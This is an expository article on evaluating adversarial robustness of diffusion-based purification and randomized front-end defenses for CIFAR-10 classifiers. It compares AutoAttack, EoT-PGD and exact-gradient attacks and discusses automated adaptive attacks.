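Nie and colleagues tested DiffPure with AutoAttack and adjoint gradients on 512 CIFAR-10 images. Robust accuracy was 70.64% at 8/255, about five points above the best adversarially trained network of the same type that used no extra data. They ran both the standard and the randomized version of AutoAttack and reported the lower accuracy. If they had counted an image as broken when either version broke it, the accuracy would have been the same or lower.

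Lee and Kim replaced the adjoint method with a surrogate of 20 denoising steps. Du, Hill and Cai later used checkpointing, which roughly doubled the running time (*Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, 2026). The table shows results for the same type of classifier at 8/255.

| Test | Attack | Gradients | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | EoT-PGD with BPDA | Identity | 81.40% |
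| Nie and colleagues | AutoAttack | Adjoint | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | EoT-PGD | Adjoint | 74.38% |
| Lee and Kim | AutoAttack | Surrogate | 63.60% |
| Lee and Kim | EoT-PGD | Surrogate | 46.84% |
| Du and colleagues | APGD with EoT | Exact | 42.75% |
| Du and colleagues | EoT-PGD | Exact | 41.76% |

The figures are not exactly comparable, because Du and colleagues used a different set of 510 images and purified each finished image 50 times to decide its label. But the drop of almost 29 points from the original AutoAttack result is far larger than the sampling margin, which is about ±4 points for 510 images.

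In Lee and Kim's tests under EoT-PGD, changing only the gradient method lowered accuracy from 74.38% to 46.84%. Accuracy was 50.12% with a coarser surrogate of 10 steps and 62.93% with one of 4 steps, so the attack got weaker as the surrogate became less like the real defense. They also tested a version of DiffPure whose denoising steps add no randomness and that is short enough for ordinary exact gradients. Its accuracy was 70.47% with the adjoint method and 35.96% with exact gradients.

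The accuracy of a defense based on a different generative model fell even further. *Stochastic Security*, mentioned earlier for averaging logits, reported 54.90% accuracy under BPDA for a purifier that takes 1,500 random steps. Du and colleagues used exact gradients to attack a version retrained with smoother activation functions, and lowered its accuracy to 6.08%. That version had 49.80% accuracy under BPDA, so the retraining explains little of the drop. Mitchel Hill, one of the defense's developers, is a coauthor of the new study.

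### Why did EoT-PGD find more than AutoAttack?

In Lee and Kim's tests, accuracy was almost 17 points lower under EoT-PGD than under AutoAttack, though both attacks used the same kind of surrogate gradients. They don't explain the gap. One possible reason is that they ran PGD for 200 steps and AutoAttack for 100.

Noise may also disrupt how APGD, the gradient attack in AutoAttack, chooses its step size. APGD halves the step size if fewer than 75% of recent steps appear to raise the loss. If each loss measurement has random error with standard deviation s, a step that truly raises the loss by m appears to raise it with probability Φ(m/(√2 · s)), which reaches 75% only when m is about 0.95s. If the true gains are smaller, APGD will tend to shorten its steps even while it is making progress. It also returns to the image with the highest measured loss, which may be the highest only because of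 random error. Among 100 images with the same true loss, the highest measurement is typically about 2.5s too high.

Du and colleagues' results suggest that these effects are small. They gave both attacks exact gradients, 100 steps and 20 draws per step, and the accuracies differed by just five images out of 510. Lee and Kim's larger gap may therefore come from the extra steps, the surrogate gradients or the way AutoAttack selects which image to return. The evidence shows that the accuracy measured with AutoAttack was much too high for this defense, but not that PGD's search is better than APGD's, because nobody has separated these causes.

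### One submission or many?

Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) argue in *DiffBreak* that a gradient attack steers the diffusion model itself, so that the purified image suits the attacker. They therefore reject the idea that purification pulls adversarial images back toward natural ones. They attribute the defense's reported robustness to inaccurate gradients and to tests that purify each adversarial image only once. According to *DiffBreak*, the robustness collapses when the attacker can submit the same image repeatedly.

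Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DiffHammer*, also criticize single tests, and argue that EoT can weaken an attack by averaging over every possible purification. Suppose that for 40% of purifications, the loss has a derivative of 1 with respect to one pixel, and raising that pixel causes a mistake. For the other 60%, the derivative is −1, but no allowed change causes a mistake. The average derivative is −0.2, so EoT lowers the pixel and causes no mistakes. An attack that considers only the vulnerable purifications raises the pixel and succeeds on 40% of runs. Submitting that image five times gives a 92% chance of at least one success. DiffHammer is designed to attack the vulnerable purifications selectively.

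Du and colleagues warn of the opposite error, stopping an attack at a random model's first mistake. The DiffAttack paper reported a robust accuracy of 46.88% for DiffPure. When Du and colleagues rechecked the attack's images with 50 purifications each, the figure rose to 61.57%. The attack was therefore weaker than reported, although exact gradients later showed that DiffPure's accuracy was lower than either figure.

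These criticisms are compatible because they concern different attackers. An attacker who can resubmit an image succeeds if the model misclassifies it once, while one who faces a system that combines 50 purifications has to change the combined label. DiffPure's accuracy of 41.76% applies to the second case.

### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Developers of newer purification defenses have accepted much of the criticism, but they still disagree about how to test.

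*NADD* (2026) follows Lee and Kim's advice and uses EoT-PGD with 20 draws alongside RobustBench's tests. *AMRM-Pure* (2026) acknowledges that AutoAttack tends to overestimate the robustness of diffusion defenses and cites evidence that EoT-PGD tests them better. It still uses AutoAttack, with full gradients, so that its results can be compared with those for adversarial training. Full gradients remove one known problem, but a lower EoT-PGD result would replace the AutoAttack figure as the upper bound on robustness.

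*TARO* (2026) tests its defense with a DiffBreak attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes to images. This attack reduced a version of DiffPure to 0.0% accuracy, and *TARO* reports that its own defense did substantially better. The defense also held up against images made to fool DiffPure, but this is a weaker test because those images were not adapted to TARO. The 0.0% can't be compared with the 41.76% above because the DiffBreak attack is designed to make changes that look small to people and has no l-infinity or l2 budget.

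Other researchers have changed the defense so that it relies less on random variation. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that diffusion models mostly evade attacks through randomness and don't remove adversarial changes. It proposes training the diffusion model on adversarial examples. *ADBM* (2024), which also proposes a successor to DiffPure, found that one kind of denoising could use fewer steps without much loss of robustness. With fewer steps, exact gradients take less compute to calculate, so outsiders can test the defense more thoroughly.

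Better gradients have reversed at least one conclusion about the original DiffPure defense. Nie and colleagues reported that putting DiffPure in front of an adversarially trained classifier made the classifier more robust. Lee and Kim found the opposite with a similar purifier. Under EoT-PGD, a classifier by Gowal and colleagues kept 69.03% accuracy without purification, 58.24% when the purifier added a moderate amount of noise and 52.97% when it added more.

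The l2 results have held up better. At a budget of 0.5, Nie and colleagues reported 78.58% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. With exact gradients, Du and colleagues measured 77.65% using 50 purifications and 70.00% using one. One likely reason for the difference from l-infinity is that an l2 change of 0.5 is only about four times the noise along its direction, compared with ten times for the largest l-infinity change, even though DiffPure adds less noise for l2 attacks.

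### A small network that hides the gradient

Gradients can steer an attack in the wrong direction even when they are exact and easy to compute. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small image-denoising network in front of an ordinary classifier. They trained only this front end, using adversarial training with a tiny learning rate for at most one pass through the data. The combined model is fully differentiable, and the front end has a shortcut connection from its input to its output, which normally helps gradients pass through a network.

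They also tested a randomized version that picks one of three such models each time it classifies an image. The table gives the accuracy of ResNet-18 classifiers on 500 CIFAR-10 images at 8/255. Like Bandits, zero-order PGD estimates the gradient from differences in the loss, but it doesn't reuse gradient information from earlier steps.

| Attack | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
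| None | 91% | 91% |
| PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | 88% | 89% |
| APGD and FAB | 75% | Not reported |
| APGD with EoT, then Square Attack | Not reported | 70% |
| Square Attack | 1% | 74% |
| Zero-order PGD | 5% | 64% |
| PGD with BPDA | 0% | 3% |

The front end stops gradient attacks, but standard AutoAttack would still expose the single model because it includes Square Attack, which uses queries instead of gradients. Choosing among models at random stops query attacks too. Square Attack compares the loss before and after each change to the image, but two queries reach the same model only a third of the time, so the difference often comes from switching models. A defense that chose randomly among three ResNet-18 classifiers without front ends kept 76% accuracy under Square Attack, although ordinary PGD reduced it to 2%.

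AutoAttack's version for randomized defenses contains only APGD, so Boytsov and colleagues added Square Attack themselves. Croce and Hein averaged Square Attack's queries when they tested randomized defenses, but Boytsov and colleagues don't describe doing this. Averaging might have made the attack more successful.

BPDA worked because the front end barely changes the image, which makes the identity function a good substitute for the front end. The same substitute failed against DiffPure, so an evaluator has to know what a defense does to the image before choosing a substitute.

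The gap was larger when the classifiers had already been adversarially trained with a small budget of 2/255. A defense that chose randomly among three such models, each with a front end, kept 90.8% accuracy under APGD and Square Attack, compared with 73.71% for the best network on RobustBench, which doesn't accept randomized defenses. When Boytsov and colleagues attacked the classifiers without their front ends and tried the resulting images on the complete model, accuracy fell to 18.2%.

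Standard AutoAttack overestimated the robustness of even a single model of this kind. The gradient attacks left accuracy at 92.4%, Square Attack lowered it to 41.0%, and the transferred images left it at 15.2%. The 51-point drop from Square Attack is a clear warning of masked gradients. An evaluator who reported 41.0% without investigating would still have overstated robustness by at least 25.8 points.

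AutoAttack does work on some randomized ensembles. Boytsov and colleagues also combined three kinds of adversarially trained network without front ends. With networks trained at 2/255, the ensemble's accuracy was 64% under ordinary PGD but 29% under AutoAttack. The networks' average accuracy was about the same as the AutoAttack figure when PGD attacked them one at a time. Averaging over random draws was enough to break this ensemble because the individual networks had usable gradients.

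The 2024 defense "Ensemble everything everywhere" combines randomness with a misleading loss surface. It feeds noisy copies of the image at several resolutions into a network and adds up predictions from several of the network's layers. A re-evaluation found that the loss surface stayed jagged even with the randomness fixed, and concluded that the defense is not robust to attacks adapted to it.

### Can anyone automate adaptation?

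These defenses were broken by adaptive attacks, which are designed after studying how a defense works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* made the best-known case for this approach in 2020 by breaking 13 defenses from leading machine-learning conferences, even though their developers had already tried adaptive attacks. Boytsov and colleagues point out that AutoAttack had overestimated the robustness of several of these models, whose accuracy under adaptive attack was close to zero.

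No single strategy worked on all 13 defenses, and the paper concluded that adaptation can't be automated. But this shows only that one fixed attack isn't enough, and a program could still choose among many strategies. In 2021, Yao and colleagues built a tool that searches over combinations of losses, attack methods and ways to bypass parts of a model. On some defenses, it found stronger attacks than AutoAttack. The front-end models suit such a search because a program can easily try replacing one component with the identity function. However, a search can only combine the building blocks it starts with, so without checkpointing among them, it might not have found the exact-gradient attack on DiffPure.

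A language model could in principle read a defense's paper and code and write a new attack. AutoAdvExBench, a 2025 benchmark by Nicholas Carlini and others, tests whether language models can break defenses without human help. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) summarizes the benchmark's results for two systems.

| System | Defenses written as exercises | Defenses from real research code |
|---|---|---|
| Best agent on the exercises | 75% | 13% |
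| Stronger language model | 54% | 21% |

The system that broke more of the exercises broke fewer of the real defenses, so success on simplified code is a poor guide to success on research code. Talluri attributes the gap to practical difficulties such as complex libraries and software versions. Even 13% is evidence against the claim that adaptation can't be automated at all. The low figures are weak evidence about current systems, because language models have improved considerably since the benchmark appeared.

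Automated checks can help, but they don't replace an adaptive attack. Talluri's testing tool checks for gradient masking before it runs compute-heavy attacks, and he reports that it was right in 92% of the cases it flagged. That figure doesn't include masked models that the tool failed to flag, which are the most likely to pass the later tests.

### What a fixed suite can certify

These cases support Croce and Hein's claim that AutoAttack is a minimum test. If AutoAttack breaks a deterministic model on most images, the model is not robust, whatever the argument for its design. But a model may pass only because the attacks had poor gradients or noisy scores to work with.

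DiffPure shows why improving the suite's search methods wouldn't be enough. APGD did almost as well as EoT-PGD once Du and colleagues gave it exact gradients and tested the finished images over many purifications. The suite can set step sizes and losses in advance, but the evaluator still has to supply correct gradients and a scoring rule that matches how the defense will be used.
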